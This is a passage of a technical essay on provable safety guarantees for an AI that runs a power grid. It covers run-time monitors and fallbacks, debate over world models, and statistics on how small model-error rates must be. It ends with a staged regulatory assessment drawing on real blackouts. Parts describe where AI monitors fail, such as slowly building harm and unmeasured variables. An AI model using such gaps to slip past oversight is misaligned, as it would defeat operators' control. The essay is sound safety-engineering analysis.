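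Platzer also gives an example of a monitor rejecting a real object's behavior. He proves that a dropped ball never bounces above its starting height, using a model in which the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball bounces a little lower each time, so it violates the monitor even though it never exceeds that height. A more cautious model that let the ball keep any share of its speed, from none to all, would cover the lower bounces too, and the height limit would still hold. A monitor based on too narrow a model will raise many false alarms, and operators may start to ignore it.

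### How much a fallback can do for the grid

A monitor could rescue the proof that failed in the table. The engineers keep 15 kilovolts as the limit on $w$ for normal operation, and the monitor calculates $w$ from the voltage readings every second. If the excess rises from 20 to 28 kilovolts in one second, then $w$ was $28 - 20/2 = 18$. The voltage, 428 kilovolts, is still safe, but $w$ has exceeded 15, so the grid has left the model's range and the fallback takes over. Suppose the fallback removes 90% of the excess every second but is too expensive for everyday use.

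The worst case is a fault that occurs when the excess is already 30 kilovolts. If the fault adds just under 25, the excess rises to just under 40 and the generators stay connected. The fallback then takes over, and even if the grid adds nearly 25 again, the excess falls below 29. So the system is safe as long as $w$ stays below 25. Without the monitor, two such faults in a row would disconnect the generators.

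With the monitor, the developer no longer has to assume that $w$ never exceeds 15, which the recordings contradict, and can instead assume that it always stays below 25, which they support. The developer still has to assume some limit, because a fault that adds 30 kilovolts in one second could disconnect the generators before the monitor has a second reading. Mitsch and Platzer state that if there is no limit on how far the real system may depart from the model, no guarantee is possible, and the monitor can only trigger the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage.

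A good fallback also shortens the time over which the detailed model has to be right. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests a design in which the AI only has to keep the system in states from which the fallback can recover. The verifier then has to look only a few steps ahead instead of a year. The fallback still needs its own long-term guarantee, but it can be for a simpler task, which for a car might be just stopping safely at the roadside. In an example about driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues give the fallback a smaller set of safety rules and a world model with weaker assumptions.

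Some systems, such as power grids, cannot simply stop. Cutting off customers is a standard emergency measure when a grid has too little power, but it tends to raise the voltage, and it could not stop the cascade in Spain. The developer therefore has to show that the fallback works for each kind of failure that might trigger it, including unexpected ones.

### Harm that a monitor sees too late

Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can correct a bad command, because the monitor can replace the command before the system acts on it. An error in the model is harder to correct, because it shows up only in physical effects that have already occurred. Their theorem for this case requires the fallback to step in when the system begins to depart from the model, which is before the monitor can measure the departure. A real system therefore needs enough margin to survive the delay. If the first unexpected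 event is the harm, such as a transformer explosion that kills an engineer, the monitor cannot prevent it, so the model has to be right in advance.

Run-time monitoring can miss harm that builds up slowly. An AI that runs electrical transformers slightly too hot can pass every check for years while their insulation decays. When several fail in one heatwave, the fallback has no spares. The developer could have the monitor track the age of the insulation, but only after someone has realised that it matters. Monitoring a long-term effect also requires a long-term model, which the developer would still have to build.

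Monitors also miss what they cannot measure. The variables that determine whether a model is accurate may have no sensor, so the monitor has to infer them from others. A grid operator might estimate the output of rooftop solar panels from nearby voltages, but more than one combination of solar output and demand could explain the same reading. A monitor can also miss changes between readings, unless the developer knows how fast the system can change. And if no instrument records that a town has lost power, the monitor can keep reporting that everything fits the model.

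Monitoring is therefore most useful when harm develops gradually, appears in variables that someone measures, and can be reversed by a fallback. These conditions hold for much of a grid's behaviour, but much less for an AI that gives medical advice or talks to the public.

### The dispute over complex settings

Two critics doubt that anyone can build useful, sound models of the settings where dangerous AI would act. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers who predict real-world failures give estimates, not guarantees. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally verified properties of its software, but not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of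 the risk.

His main concern is complexity. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to him, because a chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to anyone in the world, and nobody could know in advance whose mind to model.

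Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a developer with a world model, a specification and a verifier hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

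Ammann has replied to both. She mainly argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without anyone predicting the exact temperature. She also repeats the reply that every approach rests on assumptions and this one makes them explicit. She says the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In her view, it is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group.

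Ammann argues that checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it won't infect people, without simulating a body. The check would compare each of the virus's proteins with every protein on the cell's surface. Because it is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. This answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do, but only for infection, not for harm in general. Dickson also mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The check also needs predictions about proteins that never miss a dangerous match. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that verifying the safety of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

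Steve Omohundro, whose proposal with Max Tegmark prompted much of this criticism, has said they meant a machine that provably makes only DNA sequences on an approved list, not one that works out which sequences are safe. That is much easier to prove, and it leaves the people who write the list to judge which sequences are safe.

The critics are mostly right about human behaviour. Suppose a region has a million homes, each with a fuse that limits it to 15 kilowatts. Total household demand is then certain to be between 0 and 15,000 megawatts, whatever people do. But that range is too wide for most proofs if demand normally stays between 2,000 and 6,000 megawatts. The narrower range relies on people not all doing the same thing at once. That assumption fails if an AI sets low prices that make 100,000 cars start charging at the same time. A developer could make the assumption true by requiring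 chargers to start and stop gradually. Engineers can often restrict a machine in this way so that a simple model fits it, but they can't do the same to voters or patients.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of the critiques suggest. Ammann accepts that guarantees will not cover everything and that large neural networks are too complex to verify directly, so the approach checks the networks' actions against a world model instead. Dickson expects formal methods to keep making cars and drones safer. He also correctly expected AI to help with proofs, and his doubts were about modelling.

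Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds still disagree about whether sound models can be narrow enough to be useful outside simple, closed systems. After Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds flatly denied that they can. He added that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks part of the condition. He makes a stronger objection when he says that supporters stress narrow, well-understood fields when asked whether the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, such as secure software and protected infrastructure, would together make society much harder for a dangerous AI to attack.

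Writing assumptions down doesn't make them better supported than the ones behind a set of tests, because support depends on the measurements. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would like to see a demonstration project, and a grid would be a fair choice, since Ammann names it as a good fit. A convincing demonstration would publish the model's limits in advance, prove something useful from them, and then count how often the real grid exceeds those limits.

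## How small the chance of model error must be

Suppose the grid developer publishes every limit in the world model and proves that, within those limits, the chance of a blackout is below one in a million per year. The regulator wants to know the chance of a blackout on the real grid, which may break the limits. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to account for that possibility when the stakes are very high and the calculated risk is very low.

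They call a model adequate if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the decision requires. The total risk is then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{adequate})\,P(\text{adequate}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{inadequate})\,P(\text{inadequate})$$

The proof limits only the first factor, $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{adequate})$, to one in a million. Suppose the regulator has read all the evidence and still sees a 1% chance that the model is inadequate, in which case a blackout in any given year would have a probability of 10%. The total is

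$$10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001$$

The risk is one in a thousand per year, a thousand times the proved figure. Almost all of it comes from doubt about the model, so a better proof would not help. If the developer proved a limit of one in a billion, the total would still be one in a thousand. Reducing the doubt does help:

| Chance that the model is inadequate | Total risk of a blackout per year |
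|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 910,000 |

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about a model can lower the risk as easily as raise it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The 1% and the 10% are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If both are ten times too high, the total is still eleven times the proved figure.

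### How often careful arguments are wrong

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This estimate is only a rough guide to how often engineering models are flawed, but it leaves out flaws that nobody notices.

One of their examples is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had calculated a chance below two in a billion per year that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter. The calculation took about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. It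 used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds: the background theory may be wrong, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. A machine-checked proof removes most calculation mistakes. For a power grid, the theory of electric circuits is also very secure, so the remaining risk is mostly that the model applies it badly. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, even though they understood the theory and knew the stakes.

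Very small probabilities can still be credible. Lotteries depend on them, as Ord and colleagues note. But a lottery's organisers design the draw to fit a simple model, while a grid's engineers have to model weather, customers and old equipment as they find them.

### An error budget for each hour

The regulator can also express the doubt as a rate, using the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues: if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A year has 8,760 hours. To be 99.9% sure that the guarantee lasts a year, the developer needs

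$$(1-\epsilon)^{8760} \ge 0.999, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon \le 1 - 0.999^{1/8760} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

The model can be wrong in at most about one hour out of 8.8 million, or once in a thousand years. Steps of one second would make $\epsilon$ 3,600 times smaller, but the limit would still be one error in a thousand years. The 99.9% target is modest, since it allows the same total risk of one in a thousand as the first calculation. Keeping the risk from model error to one in a million per year would allow only one error in a million years.

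The bound depends on what counts as an error. If the model predicts ranges, an hour counts as an error when the grid's behavior falls outside the predicted range. The value of $\epsilon$ also has to hold when the AI controls the grid, not just when human operators do.

Strictly, $\epsilon$ must limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If the developer can limit only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of no error in $n$ steps is $1 - n\epsilon$. For the grid, both formulas give about 99.9%. In the earlier example of a thousand steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee falls from 37% to zero.

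The bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every model error as a failure of the guarantee. If only one error in ten led to a blackout, the model could be wrong once a century and the region would still have a 99.9% chance of avoiding a blackout in a given year.

### Why testing takes 3,000 years

The developer now has to show that the error rate is as low as one in a thousand years. Suppose the engineers compare the model with $n$ hours of measurements and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$ per hour, and the hours were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

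$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Wilks's 59 runs come from the same calculation with $p$ fixed at 5%. For $p = 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, the engineers need about 26 million hours (3,000 years) without an error. A single error in that time would raise the requirement to about 4,700 years.

Other industries have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Such targets are now known as "ultra-high" reliability.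 In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain that a system could fail to meet such a requirement and still pass any test its developers could feasibly run.

The problem already arises with cars, at failure rates well above one in a billion. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the cars were as safe as human drivers and had some fatal crashes, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

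Even 3,000 years may be too few, because the rule of three assumes that every hour is a separate, equally informative test. Thirty years of grid records contain about 263,000 hours, but they may include only four severe heatwaves. If the model's errors happen mainly in heatwaves, the developer effectively has four tests. If the model makes no errors in any of them, the 95% upper limit on its chance of an error per heatwave is still 53%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, because unreliable software may still be very likely to pass a long test.

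Faster testing helps only in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. The grid developer could speed up tests of the AI's software this way, but not tests of the world model, because finding the model's errors requires comparing it with the real grid, which nobody can speed up.

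### The aviation target

Aviation seems to offer a counterexample. For decades, its regulators have set a target of at most $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for the probability of each catastrophic failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours. Assuming a large aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The target is still in force, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers guidance on complying with the rule behind it.

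The grid developer's claim of one in a million per year is even stricter. It equals about $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, about a ninth of the aviation target.

Manufacturers can calculate how often a pump or a sensor will break because they have many of them and can count the failures. For design faults, according to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators do not ask for statistical evidence and instead accept a demonstration that the developer followed high-quality practices. A process missing from a world model is a design fault, so the aviation target is a precedent for trusting good practice without demonstrating that such a low figure has been met. Aviation also has a long record of which practices work, and developers of AI world models have no comparable record.

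Britain's nuclear regulator requires developers both to show good practice and to provide independent checks, including statistical tests. This is feasible because the regulator usually applies these requirements to systems that are one of several layers of protection, so no single system needs ultra-high reliability.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantifying it is unlikely to be practical in every case. His view is compatible with Butler and Finelli's more pessimistic argument, which is about extremely low failure rates. A grid developer could show that a model is wrong less than once in ten years, which takes thirty years of clean records.

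### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three ignores what engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes that knowledge in a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and the analyst updates the prior with the test results. But an engineer who is "90% sure the rate is very low" has not said how the other 10% is spread across higher rates. When the tests contain no errors, the answer can depend heavily on how the analyst chooses to spread it.

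Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice. The engineer states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the answer for the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the engineer has confidence $\theta$ that the yearly error rate is no higher than a goal $g$. After $n$ years without an error, a theorem of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, gives the lowest justified confidence that the rate is no higher than some larger figure $p$:

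$$C = \frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

A good model and a bad one are hardest to tell apart when the good one only just meets the goal and the bad one is only just worse than $p$.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the 275 million miles. If engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the engineers are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

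For the grid, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the model is wrong at most once in 100,000 years and wants 95% confidence that it is wrong at most once in 1,000 years. The formula requires about 750 years of error-free records, which is a quarter of what the rule of three requires but still far too long to be practical. Thirty years of such records would raise the developer's confidence only from 90% to 90.3%. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior, so the regulator should spend most of its effort checking the prior. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than once in 100,000 years, however long the test.

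Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on history, such as the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. This could work for a standard model of a transmission line. For a complete world model with an AI in charge, there is hardly any history to count, so a $\theta$ of 90% would be hard to defend.

Old records are also weaker evidence when conditions change. Zhao and colleagues consider cars that have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then move to another. If engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the cars, they need no more tests. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit in an example where a thousand safe scenarios in the old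 setting raised confidence about the new one from 84.4% to 89.9%, where it levelled off. For the grid developer, the change is the move from human operators to the AI. The regulator could hardly be 99% sure that the model will err no more often after that move.

An analysis can be cautious at one step and still reach an overly optimistic result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's software failed but not whether it gave a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when analysts try to use them conservatively. When a grid model is wrong, the operator should therefore record whether the voltage was above or below the model's range.

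### Dividing the problem into parts

A developer who cannot test the whole model for 3,000 years might test its parts. If the region has 5,000 transformers, thirty years of records cover 150,000 transformer-years. If the transformer model was never wrong in those records, the rule of three puts an upper limit of one in 50,000 per transformer per year on its error rate.

If the limit for each transformer is one error in 50,000 years, the limit for a region with 5,000 transformers is $5{,}000/50{,}000$ per year, or one error in ten years. Thirty years of clean records for the whole region would give the same limit. Counting the parts separately therefore doesn't lower the limit when an error about any one part is enough to break the guarantee.

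Data from elsewhere can help the developer. If a hundred other regions use the same type of transformer in the same way, the developer can pool their records, and thirty years from each would supply the 3,000 years. Test benches can add more data. Pooling works best for standard equipment and worst for customers, who differ between regions. It also doesn't cover how the parts interact, which the developer has to check on the whole grid.

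### Independent safeguards

Dividing the problem helps far more if harm requires two things to go wrong together. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most $1/n$, then both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$.

Suppose the grid has a run-time monitor and a fallback controller. If the developer shows that the model is wrong at most once in ten years and that the fallback fails at most once in a hundred activations, there will be at most one blackout in a thousand years. By the rule of three, showing this takes thirty years of records without a model error and about 300 tests of the fallback without a failure. A developer could realistically collect this evidence, which replaces 3,000 years of records.

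The calculation no longer holds if the same event can make both the model and the fallback fail. Suppose one in twenty of the model's errors comes from a kind of cascade that the fallback cannot stop. The region could then have a blackout every 200 years from this cause alone, and 300 tests that did not include such a cascade would not reveal the problem.

Butler and Finelli show how hard it is to establish independence by testing. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. In an experiment they cite, 27 separately written versions of a program shared far more failures than independence would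 predict.

Bishop and colleagues argue that how well a safety monitor works in a driverless car depends on the particular car. Engineers therefore cannot measure how often the monitor fails in general and multiply that by how often the car fails. For the same reason, the regulator should ask how often the fallback fails when this particular model is wrong. The 300 tests should imitate the ways the model is most likely to fail, including large cascades.

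Independent arguments can reduce doubt in the same way. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Several theories predict that they would decay at once. If they did not, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous in the collider yet harmless when made by cosmic rays, and current physics suggests they could not. And if they were stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one argument. For the grid, another team might use different data and a simple calculation to show that the fallback can keep the voltage down even if the detailed model is useless.

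### Shorter promises and less reliance

The developer could also offer a guarantee for a shorter period. By the rule of three, 99.9% assurance for any period requires a clean record about 3,000 times as long as that period. A one-day guarantee requires a little over eight years of records, and thirty years of records support a guarantee for less than four days. Renewing a one-day guarantee every day would not make the whole year safe, because if each day really had a 0.1% risk, the chance of getting through a year would be only 69%.

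Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this period the confidence horizon. Safe operation extends the horizon, which allows the operator to use the system more widely. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only a thousand. When a new type enters service, though, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in the type's whole future. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

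This method exposes the public to part of the risk of the test. It still needs a good prior, and its horizon covers less calendar time when a fleet grows quickly. An AI that runs a regional grid is harder to introduce gradually than a fleet of aircraft, although it could begin with a few batteries or a small island.

The remaining option is to rely less on the model. If human operators have to approve any order that could cause a blackout, the annual probability of a blackout when the model is inadequate might fall from 10% to 1%. With a 1% chance that the model is inadequate, the total annual risk would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. Requiring approval would slow the system down, since people cannot approve an order every second. The reduction in risk also depends on operators noticing bad orders, so the developer would have to test whether they do.

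### How much doubt a guarantee can bear

A threshold follows from the total-risk formula. Let $r$ be the risk that the proof allows, $d$ the chance that the model is inadequate and $h$ the chance of harm if it is. The proved figure is a fair description of the real risk only if

$$d \times h \ll r$$

The chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by the chance that such an error leads to harm ($h$), must be small compared with the risk that the guarantee is meant to exclude ($r$). For the grid, $r$ is one in a million and $h$ is 10%. A one-in-100,000 chance of model error would therefore double the risk, while a one-in-a-million chance would increase it by a tenth, which is probably small enough.

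*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the particle physicist Lisa Randall's remark that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the assumptions behind it are much more uncertain. It also reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster would then have only a one in a billion chance of happening, the risk would be $10^{-18}$, which is still negligible but $10^{22}$ times the physicist's upper limit.

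Applying the threshold requires a number for $d$, because a rating such as "high" or "medium" cannot be compared with one in a million. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends expressing belief in a safety claim as a probability, partly because this helps a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work. The number will be partly a judgement. Given a good record of similar models, a regulator can reasonably distinguish a doubt of 10% from one of 1%. But it is hard to see what evidence could justify one in a million for a complete grid model, since testing cannot supply that evidence and there is no history of a million similar models.

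The guarantee may still be valuable if the risk is higher. Suppose the region has had a blackout every fifty years under human operators. An AI with a total risk of one in a thousand per year would be twenty times safer, and that total is compatible with a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The developer should then quote the risk as one in a thousand, even though the proof gives one in a million, and put any further effort into improving the model and the fallback rather than tightening the proof.

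## A worked assessment of an AI that balances a power grid

When the developer of the grid AI applies for approval, the regulator follows the steps of M15, the guideline for drug models, and borrows from the FDA and NASA where M15 leaves a gap. These rules were written for medicines, devices and spacecraft, so applying them to a grid is itself a judgement. The regulator therefore notes beside each rating whether a rule settles it or whether another assessor could reasonably disagree.

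### The question and the model's role

"Will the AI cause a blackout?" is too broad for one file. A blackout can begin with a shortage of power, high voltage or a cyberattack, and each involves different parts of the world model. The regulator starts with high voltage and asks:

*During the next year, while demand is between 2,000 and 6,000 megawatts and at most two lines are out of service, will the AI's orders set off a chain of generator disconnections through high voltage?*

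The question is about disconnections rather than the voltage on the lines because of what happened in Spain in 2025. Large plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage at the relay gets too high. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) points out that when the first large group of generators disconnected, near Granada, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid there was only 417.9 kilovolts. The normal European range extends to 420. According to EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, the voltage became too high on the 220-kilovolt side. If a developer had proved that no line would exceed 440 kilovolts, that statement would still have been true when the cascade began.

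The context of use, like the question, is narrow. The world model predicts the voltage at every relay, second by second, for any orders the AI might give, and the verifier uses those predictions to put an upper limit on the chance of a cascading failure. The approval would cover only one region and one version of the AI.

The model also has to include reactive power, which plants can absorb to hold the voltage down. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. Just before the blackout they cut their output by about 500 megawatts within 48 seconds, so they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Each plant that then disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Cutting the output of solar plants is an ordinary way to balance a grid, so an AI that did it very quickly could start the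 same chain of disconnections.

### Two sets of ratings

The regulator rates two versions of the application. In the first, the developer offers only the proof, and the AI takes over the whole region on the first day. In the second, the developer adds staged trials, a run-time monitor and a backup controller.

| | Proof only | With trials, monitor and backup | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
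| Influence | High | Medium | M15's sole-support rule settles the first; the second is a judgement |
| Consequence | High | High | The FDA's scale settles both, since a blackout can kill |
| Model risk | High | High | M15 settles the first; the second is a judgement |

The consequence of a failure is the easiest entry to fill in. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the Iberian blackout cut off more than 50 million people, some of them for 16 hours. Dalrymple counted at least eight deaths.

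Influence falls only to medium because the trials will include many ordinary faults but probably no cascade, so a decision about cascades would still rest largely on the model. The regulator keeps the risk rating at high. The developer could ask for medium, like Drug B's, but the FDA rated influence as low in that case, and a badly filled vial harms only one patient.

Although the model risk is "high" in both versions, the backup cuts the clean records needed for a risk of one in a thousand per year from about 3,000 years to thirty. Trials also let the regulator rate smaller decisions separately:

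| Stage | What the AI controls | Consequence of an error | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it advises the operators | High if they follow bad advice | Code checks and replays of past faults |
| 2 | Batteries with a total of 50 megawatts | Low | Limits on how fast the AI may change its orders |
| 3 | The whole region in mild weather, with operators on duty | High | Inspected relay settings, disturbances chosen by the regulator, and 300 tests of the backup |
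| 4 | The whole region in all approved conditions | High | At least two years of the third stage without a model error, then a gradual extension to hotter weather |

The entries in this table are judgements. The low rating for the batteries rests on a simple argument that needs no detailed world model. At worst, the AI could switch them from full charging to full discharging, a change of 100 megawatts. The grid can absorb that if its operators already keep enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of a 500-megawatt power station. The argument fails if the AI switches the batteries back and forth rapidly, because repeated small pushes can build up a large swing. Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, a single converter caused an oscillation of about 0.63 cycles per second. The second stage therefore needs a limit on how fast the AI can issue orders.

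Two years without a model error in the third stage would show, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong at most 1.5 times a year in mild weather. If the backup fails at most once in a hundred activations, this cause would produce at most one blackout in about 67 years. Human operators had one in fifty years from all causes. This would be a reasonable basis for continuing, but it is far from one in a million.

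### A blackout that the standard model could not reproduce

The best-documented case of a real grid model being wrong about a large disturbance is from 10 August 1996, when a power line in the north-western United States sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power station disconnected one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power began to swing back and forth across the western grid. Little more than a minute later the main link to California disconnected, and the grid broke into four parts. The blackout affected 7.49 million customers.

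Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the north-western grid, then replayed the events in the standard model that the western utilities used. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, report that the simulated swings died away and the simulated grid stayed stable. The simulated frequency dipped only 60% as far as the real one, and the simulated voltage did not decay. In the real grid, damping had reached −7.62% by the end, so each swing was about 60% larger than the one before. Had a verifier existed in 1996, it could have proved from the standard model that the grid would recover.

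Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- They replaced a crude model of the direct-current link to California with a detailed one.
- They added the automatic control that had told three large power stations to make up for the lost power.
- They stopped the large steam turbines from responding to the fall in frequency, because many real ones take minutes to do so.
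- They added the voltage controls of the power stations on the lower Columbia River.
- They replaced some of the customers' demand with electric motors, to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

With these changes, the simulated swings grew by about 50% each time, close to the real figure. The five changes corrected errors in how the model represented controls and customers. None altered the equations for ordinary transmission lines, so a regulator has good reason to trust some parts of a grid model much more than others.

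The engineers calibrated the model to this blackout, so the good match at the end doesn't validate it. They added the motors because the simulated swings still died away too quickly after the other four changes. They needed a different disturbance to test the model. The grid AI's developer will have the same problem with the Iberian cascade, which grid modellers have already studied.

### Settings that do not match the equipment

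A more recent problem involves inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Since 2016 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, has analysed ten large disturbances in which plants with inverters cut their output, by about 15,000 megawatts in total. Planners had not predicted these events. *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (NERC, 2025) reports that NERC's own studies could not reproduce how the plants and the grid had behaved.

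To find out why, NERC (2025) collected data on 150 plants and compared the settings owners reported from the field with those in planners' whole-grid models.

| Setting | What it determines | Share of plants that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | Whether the plant reacts to changes in frequency at all | 87% |
| Down-droop | How strongly it cuts output when the frequency is high | 30% |
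| Low-frequency deadband | How far the frequency must fall before it reacts | 35% |
| Low-voltage threshold | When it switches to its emergency mode for low voltage | 27% |
| High-voltage threshold | When it switches to its emergency mode for high voltage | 37% |

In a region with forty such plants, a model of this quality would have the right high-voltage threshold for about fifteen. Many owners had to ask manufacturers for their own settings and may have reported some incorrectly, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model is wrong. Either way, nobody could rely on the records for a proof about high voltage.

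Some mismatches between models and equipment are deliberate. Slides by Quint for NERC report that manufacturers, owners and planners acknowledged this. Planners had been using the same tests to check whether a model was accurate and whether the plant could safely connect, which rewarded owners for submitting models that "look good". A developer who needs a proof to succeed has a similar incentive to choose a world model in which it does.

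Some of the evidence is encouraging. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reported in its *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) that no such disturbance in Texas reached 500 megawatts in 2025. This suggests that the equipment there coped well, but it does not show that the models were accurate. RTO Insider's *MOD-026* reports that FERC, the US energy regulator, has accepted five standards on model validation and data sharing for these plants. NERC (2025) has drafted separate definitions of model verification and model validation. However, according to Williams's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, inverter models that do not match real behaviour are still an enforcement priority in 2026.

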